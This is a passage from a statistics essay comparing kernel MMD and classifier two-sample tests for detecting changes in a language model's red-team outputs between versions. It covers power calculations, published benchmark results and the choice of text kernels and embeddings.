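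Cheng and Cloninger compared the logit and accuracy tests on samples from a standard normal distribution and from a mixture in which 8% of the draws came from a narrow bump around 3. With 200 observations for training and 200 for testing, the logit test had a power of about 80% and the accuracy test about 20%.

Most of that gap probably comes from imperfect training. Cheng and Cloninger calculate that with a perfectly trained network the two statistics would have almost the same signal-to-noise ratio, 0.27 for logits and 0.26 for bare predictions. But away from the bump the true logit is only about 0.08 from zero, so a small fitting error can flip the prediction for a large share of the data there while hardly changing the mean logit. Fitting errors are larger when training data is scarce, which is a good reason to prefer logits with 50 outputs per version. However, an overfitted network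 can be extremely confident and wrong, and a few huge logits can then dominate the mean. The power of both network tests also varied a lot between repetitions, which Cheng and Cloninger attribute to unstable training, possibly from too little data.

They also ran a Gaussian-kernel MMD test on all 400 observations. It had a power of 47% with the median bandwidth and 57% with the best of seven. So a kernel test that uses the whole sample can still have less power than a classifier test if none of the available kernels suits the difference.

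### An accuracy test is an MMD test

Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of classifier test are MMD tests with a particular kernel. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an output, positive when it predicts one version and negative when it predicts the other. For the accuracy test, the kernel is

k(x, y) = ¼ if f(x) and f(y) are both positive, and 0 otherwise

and the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and one half. To check this, take a classifier that is right 70% of the time on each version. It gives positive scores to 70% of one version's outputs and 30% of the other's. The feature map sends an output to ½ if its score is positive and to 0 otherwise, so the mean embeddings are 0.35 and 0.15. They are 0.2 apart, which is also 0.7 − 0.5.

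For the logit test the kernel is k(x, y) = f(x)f(y), and the MMD is the absolute difference between the two mean logits.

The important differences between these tests are how much they learn from the version labels and whether they can still use every output afterwards. Describing the choice as "kernel against classifier" is therefore slightly misleading.

| Test | What it learns from the labels before testing | Outputs it tests |
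|---|---|---|
| MMD with the median bandwidth | Nothing | All |
| MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE | Nothing (they combine many kernels within the test) | All |
| MMD with a deep kernel | Features | Held-out |
| C2ST with logits | A scoring function | Held-out |
| C2ST with accuracy | A yes-or-no rule | Held-out |

Recent comparisons make the same distinction. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) groups competing tests by whether they split the sample. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) gives the learned tests equal amounts of training and test data, and runs MMDAgg on both parts combined.

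A deep kernel test and a logit test can use the same network architecture, but training fixes the logit test's whole scoring function and only the deep kernel's features. The held-out outputs then determine which combination of those features separates the versions. Liu and colleagues found that the deep kernel had more power on average, though they used sample sizes in the hundreds or thousands.

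Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* that if the tester has to split the data anyway, it is better to learn a single function than a kernel, because the other features in a trained kernel mostly add noise. Their test learns this witness function on the training half and compares its mean on the old and new outputs in the other half. The logit test makes the same calculation, but its classifier is trained to reduce prediction errors, whereas the witness function is trained to directly maximise the gap between the two means relative to the function's standard deviation, the ratio that determines power. A later version, AutoTST, fits the function with automated machine-learning software, and *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* uses it as one of its baselines.

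Kübler and colleagues showed when splitting the data is worthwhile, in experiments with 100 observations per sample from a version of the Blobs data. With a good kernel fixed in advance, the tests that used the full sample had more power than the witness tests. When the bandwidth had to be selected from ten candidates, the witness version of MMD outperformed the ordinary MMD test with a split for most splitting ratios. They did not include MMDAgg, so their results don't show whether a developer should use that or a witness test.

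### The right rate and a worse constant

Ramdas and colleagues found that a classifier test needs only a constant factor more samples than a test that compares the two distributions directly. This surprised them because learning a good classifier is harder than deciding whether two distributions differ. They cite Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one.

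*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares a test based on the held-out accuracy of Fisher's discriminant with Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the two sample means after adjusting for the covariance. The comparison uses two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. It assumes that the sample size and the number of features grow together, while the difference shrinks enough that detecting it stays hard. The power of both tests depends in the same way on the sample size, the number of features and the size of the difference, but the accuracy test needs at least √π, or about 1.77, times as many samples to reach the same power. By that ratio, a developer using the accuracy test would need 89 outputs per version to match Hotelling's test with 50.

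The loss in their formula has two factors. Splitting the data evenly, which they show is the best choice when the samples are equal in size, multiplies the signal by 0.71. Counting correct predictions instead of averaging scores multiplies it by another 0.80. A test that averaged the discriminant's scores would avoid the second factor and need about 1.41 (√2) times as many samples as Hotelling's test, which is the same factor the cross-MMD loses by splitting.

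Kim and colleagues find the same 1.77 when they leave out the covariance adjustment and compare the corresponding classifier with a test on the plain squared distance between the means. That distance is MMD² with the inner product x·y as the kernel, so their theory includes one direct comparison between a classifier test and a kernel test. The comparison favours the kernel test, because a shift in the mean is exactly what this kernel measures. The classifier test does relatively better when the data have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The result concerns linear classifiers and large samples, so 1.77 is not a prediction for a neural network and 50 texts.

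*Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proves that several other classes of distributions also have accuracy tests whose sample requirements grow at close to the best possible rate. That rate leaves out constant factors, which matter a great deal with 50 outputs per version.

Kim and colleagues recommend a test tailored to the expected difference when data is scarce or has little structure, provided the tester can specify that difference. They recommend a flexible classifier for abundant or highly structured data, where the difference is hard to specify. Red-team outputs are both scarce and highly structured, so the choice of test depends on whether the developer can say what change to look for. A developer can build a statistic around "more compliance with harmful requests", but "any change in behaviour" is too vague.

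### Ways around the split

Classifier tests can avoid giving up half the sample in several ways, each with a drawback.

Cross-fitting can increase power without needing more outputs. The tester trains a classifier on one half of the data and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves. With 20 outputs per version, each half contains 20 outputs, and a threshold of 15 correct out of 20 has a false-alarm rate of only 2.1%. The tester can therefore report a change if either half reaches 15 and still keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. At 70% accuracy, this raises the power from 42% to about 66%, if the two results are close to independent. Adding the two counts together might use the data better, but the total doesn't follow a binomial distribution, because each half is used to train the classifier that is tested on the other. Each classifier also still learns from only 20 outputs.

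Retraining the classifier after every shuffle of the labels gives a valid threshold however the data are reused, even if one trains the classifier and measures its accuracy on all 100 outputs. One could do the same with a deep kernel. A thousand rounds of training are practical for a simple classifier on short vectors, but would take a great deal of compute for a fine-tuned language model.

However, retraining doesn't prevent overfitting. A very flexible classifier separates shuffled groups just as well as real ones, so the test has no power. The same happens when a test takes the maximum over too rich a set of kernels. In simulations with 200 observations per group and 200 features, Kim and colleagues found that measuring accuracy on the training data gave slightly less power than splitting. They report that it tends to give more power than splitting when there are few features or the samples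 are small. In the simulations they show, both methods had less power than the direct tests on the means.

Random forests are a neater way to use every output for both training and testing. A forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the data. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) classifies each output using only the trees that were not trained on it, which gives an "out-of-bag" error without a separate test set. These errors depend on one another, so the method, called hypoRF, sets its threshold by shuffling the labels and growing a new forest for each shuffle, which is practical with 100 outputs. The trees still have to learn the difference from a small sample, and the texts must be converted to numbers first.

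That form could be an embedding, a vector of numbers that a pretrained model assigns to a text. If the embedding model stays frozen, the tester only has to train a simple classifier on top. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with images, using features from a network trained on natural images so that their tests would compare how realistic the images were. On raw pixels, all their tests could separate real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generator left faint checkerboard patterns.

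Frozen features help with small samples because the classifier has less to learn, but the number of features still matters. With 768 features and the same 10 training outputs per version, the discriminant formula gives an accuracy of about 52% when the ideal is 70%. The tester can first reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions without using the labels, but this may remove the difference between the versions. A kernel test can use the same embeddings without any training, so they don't give the classifier an advantage over it.

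A classifier trained on earlier pairs of versions removes the need to split the outputs into training and test sets, which makes the 81% power calculated above attainable. But like a kernel trained that way, it may transfer poorly to a new pair. If the last update made refusals shorter and this one makes them longer, the old classifier will be wrong more often than right, so the tester should also count unusually low accuracy as evidence of a change. With 40 outputs, this raises the threshold from 26 to 27 correct and lowers the power at 70% accuracy from 81% to 70%.

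The developer may also have many outputs from the old version and few from the new one. *LOTTERY* (2026) proposes a method for this case that learns only from the larger reference sample, here the old outputs. This leaves all the new outputs for the test, but the method can learn only how the old version's outputs vary, and the new version may differ in some other way.

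## Measured power at small sample sizes on standard benchmarks

According to the theory so far, kernel tests have the advantage on small samples if one of their kernels suits the difference. Benchmarks can test this because the experimenter knows how the two sources differ and can draw as many samples as needed. The benchmarks below use numbers and small images rather than text.

### A head-to-head with equal data

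*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, from October 2026, applies both kinds of test to the same samples, with 1,000 repetitions per setting at the 5% level. Its first benchmark is the Blob data, with nine clusters that are round in one sample and mostly stretched in the other. The second is MNIST, handwritten digits with each image shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. One sample contains all ten digits, and the other lacks all the even digits in the easiest case and only the 8s in the hardest.

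MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the median-heuristic test used every observation for testing. The two classifier tests, AutoTST and a random forest judged by its accuracy, trained on half of each sample and tested on the other half. Another kernel test chose its bandwidth on one half of each sample and tested on the other. The table gives the power of each test, and the tests in the last two rows use Gaussian kernels. The simulation error is at most about ±0.03.

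| Test | Blob, 90 per sample | Blob, 180 | Blob, 360 | MNIST, 200 per sample, no even digits | MNIST, no 4, 6 or 8 | MNIST, no 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDAgg | 0.123 | 0.405 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.087 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.104 |
| Random-forest C2ST | 0.058 | 0.181 | 0.559 | 0.971 | 0.433 | 0.089 |
| AutoTST | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.492 | 0.989 | 0.530 | 0.096 |
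| MMD, bandwidth chosen on half | 0.097 | 0.195 | 0.557 | 0.417 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| MMD, median heuristic | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.254 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

On Blob with 180 points per sample, the adaptive kernel tests had more than twice the power of the forest. By interpolation between sample sizes, MMDAgg needs about 220 points per sample to match the forest's power with 360. With 90 points per sample, every test was weak, and no test that used only those points had power above 0.15. A developer with 50 outputs per version would have almost no chance of detecting a difference this subtle.

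On MNIST the adaptive kernel tests beat the forest in four of the five cases, and in the hardest case no test had much power. AutoTST came closer to the kernel tests than the forest did. When the second sample lacked the 6s and 8s, it matched MMDAgg (power of 0.256 against 0.252), while MMD-FUSE reached 0.309. The forest's results slightly understate what it learned, because accuracy can only take certain values and the forest's false-alarm rate was 3.4% to 4.2%, below the permitted 5%.

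The median-heuristic test performed poorly although it used all the data. On Blob, its power stayed close to the false-alarm rate even with 360 points, and on MNIST, both classifiers had much higher power. The paper's new test also uses every observation and needs no training. It checks whether a noisy path from one sample to the other looks the same in reverse. On Blob, it had higher power than MMDAgg from 180 points upwards (0.526 against 0.405 at 180).

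### What splitting costs and what the kernel contributes

On Blob with 360 points, the kernel test that splits its data had almost the same power as the forest (0.557 against 0.559), while MMDAgg, which doesn't split, reached 0.935. So the kernel test's advantage over the forest on Blob disappears when it has to set aside half its observations.

The "oracle" tests use a second sample of equal size to choose their bandwidth. With 180 points for testing and 180 more for choosing the bandwidth, the Gaussian oracle had a power of 0.514. MMDAgg had a power of 0.405 with 180 points in total and 0.935 with 360. Compared with MMDAgg on 180 points, power was therefore about 11 percentage points higher when the extra sample was used to choose a bandwidth, and 53 higher when MMDAgg used it for testing.

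On MNIST, the split kernel test had much lower power than the forest, with 0.417 against 0.971 in the easiest case. The forest also had higher power than the oracle kernels in all five cases, although the oracle tests used twice as many images and had a further sample for tuning. Sample splitting can't explain the second result, so the kernels must have suited the data poorly.

The cause is probably how these kernels measure distance. They divide the difference at each pixel by the median difference at that pixel, or by 0.0001 if the median is smaller. The outer ring holds 24 of the 49 pixels and is blank in most images, so its pixels mostly get the 0.0001 divisor, and a faint mark there makes two images look completely different. The tuned versions multiply all the divisors by a common factor between about 1,000 and 1,000,000. This stops faint marks in the margin from dominating, but differences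 in the centre then count for almost nothing. An ordinary median heuristic, with one bandwidth for the overall distance, might perform considerably better than the table suggests.

Together, the two benchmarks support the kernel test only when it uses every observation and has a suitable kernel. The median-heuristic test shows that using every observation is not enough on its own, and the split test on Blob shows the same for a reasonable kernel.

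### Comparisons that a classifier wins

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, also from October 2026, includes benchmarks where a learned test beats MMDAgg with the same total data. In each benchmark, the first sample contains one class of image, and the second replaces 10% of those images with another class. The second samples are handwritten 3s with some 8s, CT slices of left lungs with some right lungs, and pictures of sneakers with some ankle boots. A developer faces a similar problem when a new model version behaves differently on one prompt in ten.

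The table counts all the images each test received per sample, including those used for training.

| Test | 3s and 8s, 200 | 3s and 8s, 400 | Lungs, 200 | Lungs, 400 | Shoes, 200 | Shoes, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTST | 0.168 | 0.416 | 0.312 | 0.636 | 0.392 | 0.624 |
| MMDAgg | 0.136 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.964 |
| Neural C2ST with logits | 0.044 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
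| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.084 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.128 | 0.172 |

AutoTST had higher power than MMDAgg at every sample size on the digit and lung images, while MMDAgg had higher power at every size on the shoe images. The margins at 200 images are uncertain because each figure comes from only five training runs, with 50 test sets per run, and AutoTST's power on the lung images varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.17. At 100 images per sample, power on the digit images was 0.120 for AutoTST and 0.100 for MMDAgg, too close to tell which test is better.

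These wins don't extend to classifier tests in general. At 200 images per sample, the neural classifier tests based on logits and on accuracy both did little better than chance on all three datasets. A developer who trains a neural network on a small sample of outputs could therefore get much less power than MMDAgg would give.

The winners may differ because an ankle boot differs from a sneaker across much of the picture, which changes the distance between images a lot. An 8 differs from a 3 in a few strokes, and two people's 3s may differ by more than that. A fixed kernel on pixels would then suit the shoes better than the digits.

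The paper's own tests also split the data. They train a denoising network on each sample, then check which network better reconstructs the held-out images. All four variants beat MMDAgg on the lung images at every sample size, so the benefit of training outweighed the loss of test observations there. On the shoe images, only one variant beat MMDAgg at every size.

The size of the change mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 digit images per sample, increasing the share of 8s from 10% to 30% raised the power of one test variant from 0.096 to 0.820.

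### Earlier evidence from deep kernels

The best-known earlier comparison is by Liu and colleagues, who introduced the deep kernel. They compared real MNIST digits with images from a generative network. At a stated sample size of 200, the deep kernel had a power of 0.555, compared with 0.234 for the logit classifier and 0.188 for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth. At 400, these rose to 0.996, 0.706 and 0.363.

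Those sample sizes are smaller than the true totals. Each test trained on 200 images per source and tested on another 200, so the first result needed 400 images per source, plus a validation set of the same size for choosing the training settings. Every test followed this scheme, including the Gaussian kernel, so the study doesn't show how a kernel test on the full sample would have performed.

The advantage of the deep kernel also depended on the data. The Higgs benchmark describes particle collisions by four measurements that carry very little information about whether a Higgs boson appeared. With 1,000 collisions per source for training and another 1,000 for testing, the tuned Gaussian kernel had the highest power at 0.132, compared with 0.113 for the deep kernel and 0.097 for the logit classifier. With 3,000, the deep kernel and the logit classifier had nearly equal power, at 0.403 and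 0.399, and the Gaussian kernel had 0.376. With 5,000, the deep kernel reached 0.699 and the Gaussian kernel 0.659, both well above the logit classifier's 0.447.

Liu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the kernel's form from that of the training goal. The deep kernel is trained for the ratio MMD²/σ, and a classifier is trained for prediction. On MNIST at a sample size of 400, training the logit test for that ratio instead of for prediction raised its power from 0.706 to 0.935. Using the deep kernel as well raised it to 0.996.

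Averaged over four datasets, the results were:

| Statistic | Trained for prediction | Trained for MMD²/σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 0.658 | 0.704 |
| Deep kernel | 0.597 | 0.761 |

The deep kernel helped only when it was trained to maximize test power. But switching to that goal lowered the logit test's power on the Higgs data from 0.399 to 0.295.

In the newer experiments with 10% contamination, the deep kernel had far less power than MMDAgg on all three image datasets. A developer with 50 outputs per version therefore has little reason to train a deep kernel from scratch.

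### Why extra dimensions weaken a fixed kernel

The number of dimensions also affects power, by an amount that depends on how the difference between the distributions grows with it. If every coordinate shifts by the same amount, each new coordinate adds evidence. Gretton and colleagues used such a shift in one experiment, and power fell only slowly with dimension. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that such experiments make the problem easier as the dimension grows. For a fair comparison, they hold constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. It stays the same if the distributions differ in only one coordinate and the added coordinates are pure noise.

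Under that rule power falls. Suppose two Gaussian distributions have d independent coordinates with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by a vector δ. With the bandwidth from the median heuristic and large d, Reddi and colleagues find

MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (e · σ² · (d + 2))

so MMD² shrinks roughly as 1/d. The reason is that a Gaussian kernel sees only the total distance between two points, and the noise coordinates dominate it. The average squared distance between two points from the same source is 2σ²d. A shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate adds σ² to the average squared distance between the sources. With 768 coordinates, a typical size for a text embedding, that is an increase of 1 part in 1,536.

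Changing the bandwidth doesn't remove the problem. In this example the median heuristic gives the best rate, and a bandwidth that grows more slowly than √d makes MMD² shrink exponentially. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, even the median bandwidth is small enough to cause exponential shrinkage, and a larger one restores the 1/d rate. With the median bandwidth, MMD² shrinks faster for a difference in one coordinate's variance than for a shift in its mean, roughly as 1/d².

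The error in estimating MMD² has a bound that doesn't grow with dimension, which some readers have taken to mean that dimension does no harm. But a test has to tell MMD² apart from zero, and that gets harder as MMD² shrinks. On the other hand, the 1/d rate exaggerates the loss of power, because the noise in the estimate shrinks too. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, derive the power for a faster version of MMD that uses each observation in only one comparison:

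power ≈ Φ( √n · Ψ² / √(8d + 8Ψ²) − z )

Here n is the number of observations per sample, Ψ is ‖δ‖/σ, and z is 1.645 at the 5% level. When the shift is small, n must grow in proportion to d to keep the power constant. The ordinary MMD estimate, which uses all pairs, is less sensitive to d. With the inner product as its kernel, n needs to grow only in proportion to √d.

### Which differences favour a classifier

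High dimension alone doesn't favour a classifier, because it also makes the classifier harder to train. A classifier does better if it can find the few coordinates that differ between versions and ignore the rest. The following rough calculation assumes 50 outputs per version, 768 independent Gaussian coordinates and a shift of one standard deviation in one of them. The classifiers train on half the outputs.

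| Test | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| Difference in means at the right coordinate, known in advance | over 0.99 |
| Largest difference in means over all 768 coordinates | 0.84 |
| Classifier that picks the best coordinate on the training half | 0.48 |
| Squared distance between the means over all coordinates | 0.16 |
| Fisher's discriminant on all coordinates | 0.07 |

With 10 coordinates instead of 768, the squared distance between the means (MMD with the inner-product kernel) would have a power of about 0.96. With 768, it has less power than a classifier that selects one coordinate, even though that classifier selects the right one only about 57% of the time. Fisher's discriminant, also a classifier, gives some weight to every coordinate and has the lowest power of all.

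The test on the largest difference beats both classifiers. It uses every output and amounts to an adaptive kernel test with one kernel per coordinate and a threshold that accounts for all 768 coordinates. A kernel test can therefore work well on a difference in one coordinate if its collection includes kernels that compare coordinates separately. A collection of Gaussian kernels that differ only in bandwidth doesn't meet this condition, because every kernel uses the total distance.

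Measured results for this kind of difference come from much larger samples. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* includes a benchmark with 10 coordinates in which the two sources differ only in the correlation between one pair of coordinates. With 1,000 observations per sample, the best classifier had a power of 0.152 and MMDAgg 0.120, a difference within the noise. With 2,000, the logit classifier had 0.456 and MMDAgg 0.296. With 4,000, AutoTST had the highest power, 0.828, and MMDAgg had overtaken the logit classifier, 0.696 to 0.552. A classifier may suit this kind of difference, but it still needs enough observations to learn from.

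Other differences are hard to see in any single coordinate, so a test has to construct the relevant feature first. With the 3s and 8s, for example, neither AutoTST nor MMDAgg had a power above 0.12 at 100 images per sample, even though the second sample always contained exactly ten 8s and the first contained none. Someone who could recognise an 8 and had decided beforehand to count them would get a p-value below 0.001 every time.

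## Turning text into something a test can compare

The benchmarks in the previous section use numbers and small images, which can be compared by subtracting one list of numbers from another and measuring the size of the difference. Distance between texts is harder to define because texts differ in length, one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. A developer therefore first has to decide what makes two outputs similar, and that decision largely determines which changes a test can detect.

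### Five ways to score two outputs

Suppose a red-team prompt asks how to break into a house. The old version refuses politely, and the new version refuses but includes one harmful step. Both versions also vary their wording for no particular reason, so it is useful to compare the new response with a harmless rewording of the old one.

- Plain refusal: "Sorry, I can't help you break into a house."
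- Leaking refusal: "Sorry, I can't help you break into a house. Try the back window."
- Reworded refusal: "I'm afraid I can't help you break into a house."

A good kernel for this purpose would place the plain refusal close to the reworded one and further from the leaking one. Identical texts score 1 in the table. The calculation treats each word as a unit and ignores punctuation.

| Kernel | Plain and leaking | Plain and reworded |
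|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Substring counts | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Position-by-position match, up to 50 words | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Word counts | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian kernel on embeddings | depends on the encoder | depends on the encoder |

The exact-match kernel is 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. It is characteristic, so with enough data it would detect any difference. But Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a small sample may contain no duplicates. If all 100 outputs are different, every similarity is 0, so the estimate of MMD² is 0 for the real labels and for all 999 shuffles. The p-value is then 1, even if the new version has started answering in another language. Repeats are rare because so many wordings are possible. If both versions picked from the same million equally likely answers, 100 outputs would contain a repeat only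 about 0.5% of the time.

Red-team samples are a partial exception because models often reuse a stock refusal, so exact match can detect a change in how often that refusal appears. It still gives no information about the unusual answers, which are the ones a red team cares about.

The substring kernel counts how often every run of consecutive words appears in each text, multiplies the two counts for each run, and adds up the products. The plain refusal contains 45 such runs, and the leaking refusal contains all of those plus 46 others. Dividing 45 by √(45 × 91), so that each text scores 1 with itself, gives 0.70. This kernel is also characteristic, and it works even when no whole output repeats. However, it is slow to compute, and long shared passages dominate the score. A shared nine-word passage produces 45 matching runs, while a shared four-word step produces only 10, so stock phrasing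 can mask the leak.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two outputs have the same word, after padding the shorter one with blanks. With a limit of 50 words, the plain and leaking refusals agree on the first 9 words and the last 37 blanks, or 46 of the 50 positions. The reworded refusal opens with two words instead of one, which shifts every later word by one place. It therefore agrees with the plain refusal only on the last 40 blanks, so the harmless rewording counts as a bigger change than the leak.

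Because this kernel sums over positions, its MMD² only compares how often each word appears at each position, so it can't detect a change in how words combine. Suppose the old version answers "No, leave" half the time and "Sure, enter" the other half, while the new one answers "No, enter" and "Sure, leave" equally often. Each word is as common at its position as before, so MMD² is zero. Still, Gao and colleagues found that, on real model outputs, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples of the string kernels they tried.

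A word-count vector has one entry per word in the vocabulary, giving the number of times that word appears in the text. The scores in the table are inner products of these vectors, scaled so that each text scores 1 with itself, but one can also apply a Gaussian kernel to the vectors. Because the vectors ignore word order, a shift in position no longer matters, but "Don't lock the door, open it" and "Don't open the door, lock it" get identical vectors.

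All four kernels depend on shared words. If the new version suggests a back window in one answer and a copied key in another, these kernels give the two leaks a low similarity. Embeddings are meant to solve this. A pretrained encoder maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and a Gaussian kernel then computes similarity from the distances between them.

An encoder can still miss the leak. Many encoders average the vectors of all the words in a text, so a ten-word step in a 300-word reply contributes only about 3% of the average. Others cut texts at a fixed length, and *Open CDLM* (2026), which uses MMD on embeddings to compare generated text with real text, notes that they can't detect edits after the cut. With such an encoder, a reply that starts by refusing but complies in its last paragraph would look like an ordinary refusal.

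All of these kernels are also sensitive to the topic of the prompt. Gao and colleagues avoid this by setting the similarity to zero unless two outputs answer the same prompt. *DistDNA* (2026), a method for fingerprinting language models, also compares embeddings prompt by prompt. Both approaches need several outputs per prompt. If each version produces one output for each of 50 prompts, no two outputs from the same version answer the same prompt, so there are no "within" similarities to average. The developer would have to use fewer prompts and collect more outputs for each, or use the matched form of MMD² described earlier, which compares outputs across prompts.

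### A direct comparison on news articles

In *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a kernel test and a classifier test on the same real texts from AG News, a collection of articles on four topics: world news, sports, business, and science and technology. For each of the six pairs of topics, they drew 100 or 500 articles per topic and tested for a difference at the 5% level. To measure false alarms, they also drew both groups from the same topic.

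Their MMD test used word counts. Their C2ST trained a random forest on features from Word2Vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. They compared both with their own new entropy-based test.

| Test | Average power, 100 per group | Average power, 500 per group | False alarms, 100 per group | False alarms, 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on word counts | 0.53 | 0.64 | 4.0–5.1% | 0% |
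| Random-forest C2ST on Word2Vec | 0.15 | 0.81 | 5.5–7.2% | 5.4–6.9% |
| Entropy test, ten splits | 0.94 | 1.00 | 2.1–3.1% | 3.3–5.4% |

MMD beat the classifier on all six pairs of topics with 100 articles per group, but the classifier beat MMD on all six with 500. This looks like what one would expect if kernel tests work better on small samples and classifiers on large ones.

The crossover is probably not real, or at least this experiment doesn't establish it. With 500 articles per group, the MMD test never raised a false alarm on any of the four topics, though a 5% test should do so about one time in twenty. Its threshold was far too strict, which lowered its power by an unknown amount. For world news against science and technology, its power fell slightly with five times as much data, from 0.620 to 0.605. An ordinary permutation test would have had a false-alarm rate close to 5%, so I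 suspect the threshold was set some other way.

With 100 articles, the choice of features might explain MMD's lead. Calibration doesn't, because both tests had roughly the right false-alarm rate. If the classifier was tested on half of the articles, a power of 0.15 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%. Sports reports and world news use very different words, so a classifier trained on 50 examples of each should do much better. An accuracy of 70% would have given a power of 99%. The Word2Vec features evidently gave the forest very little useful information, so its poor result is weak evidence about classifier tests in general.

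Xu and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 documents, each 25 words long, that differed only in how strongly the words within a document depended on one another. When all the words in a document were equally correlated, the classifier detected the smallest difference more often than MMD in all six settings, though sometimes only barely (0.157 against 0.123 in one setting, 0.088 against 0.087 in another). Each test led in three settings at the next size up, and MMD led in all six for the two largest differences. The classifier's slightly higher false-alarm rate may account for part of its lead on the smaller differences. Even so, these simulations don't support the claim that a kernel test is always better at finding subtle differences in small samples.

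The entropy test beat both methods on the news articles. It works as follows:

1. Set aside part of each group and train a small neural language model on those articles together.
2. Use the model to calculate how predictable each remaining article is, as the average log-probability of its words.
3. Compare the average predictability of the two groups, much as in a t-test.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and combine the p-values.

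Even with a single split, its average power with 100 articles per group was 0.87. So a test that uses some of its data for training can beat a kernel test on a small sample of text if the statistic it learns suits the difference between the groups. (The most powerful way of combining the splits reached a power of 0.98, but its false-alarm rate rose as high as 9.9% with 500 articles.) The entropy test compares only predictability, so it could miss a change in which a new version replaced a stock refusal with an equally predictable harmful answer.

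### Which changes the encoder and bandwidth let through

A kernel can miss a difference that is present in the embedding. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, tested this on embeddings of music, audio and images. They drew two samples of 780 items from the same collection, altered one sample in a known way, and ran a permutation test. One alteration, a mean shift, moved every point by the same amount. Another, a rotation, kept the average and the overall spread but changed which features vary together. By a standard measure, the rotation moved the distribution at least as far as the shift did.

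With the median bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel detected the mean shift in every run but the rotation in at most 4 of 20 runs. The table shows how the results on music embeddings depended on the bandwidth.

| Squared bandwidth, as a multiple of the median squared distance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation detected, out of 20 runs | 1 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
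| Mean shift detected, out of 20 runs | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With a wide bandwidth σ, MMD² is approximately ‖difference in means‖²/σ². Differences in spread or correlation appear only in terms that shrink as 1/σ⁴. The test with the median bandwidth still detected a change in overall spread in every run when every point moved 10% closer to the average. A developer who uses the median heuristic on embeddings is therefore mostly testing whether the average embedding or the overall spread has changed. That may be enough if the new version is a little more compliant on every prompt, but not if it has become stricter on some prompts and looser on others in a way that leaves the average and the overall spread unchanged.

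Always choosing a narrow bandwidth doesn't solve the problem, because on image embeddings even the best single Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A kernel based on the sum of absolute differences between features detected it in 20 of 20. MMDAgg, which combined both types of kernel, detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs in every space. It took about 16 times as long as a single kernel, which hardly matters for 100 outputs. On image embeddings, the median-bandwidth test needed 10,000 images per side to detect the rotation in every run.

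One of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's controls, which displaced 2% of the points in the music embeddings, is closer to a rare leak. No configuration detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs, even with 780 items per side. The study used no text and ran no classifier tests, so its detection rates don't transfer directly to red-team outputs.

Bandwidth can matter just as much in low dimensions. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) studies a related test of whether two distributions differ by more than a set tolerance. On two-dimensional data with a sample size of 150, the power of MMD was 0.90 at 0.3 times the median bandwidth, 0.33 at the median and 0.04 at twice the median.

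For text, a good encoder may make the choice of kernel less important. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) applied three versions of a kernel test to embeddings of oncology notes, with a sample size of 1,500. All three, including one designed around a deep kernel, had power of about 83%. But the paper warns that different texts can get the same embedding, and then no kernel can tell them apart. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) found that the choice of encoder affected power. In one simulation with 5,000 observations and a yes-or-no outcome, tests that included the embedding used to generate the data had power between 55% and 97%, and tests without it did no better and often worse.

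*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) notes that MMD scores are not on the same scale when the bandwidth is recomputed for each comparison. If the MMD is 0.1 between versions 1 and 2 and 0.2 between versions 2 and 3, the second update didn't necessarily change the model more. Each p-value is still valid, but a developer who wants to track the size of changes over time should fix the encoder and bandwidth in advance. *Open CDLM*, for example, sets its bandwidth on a separate set of texts.

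### A nearest-neighbour alternative

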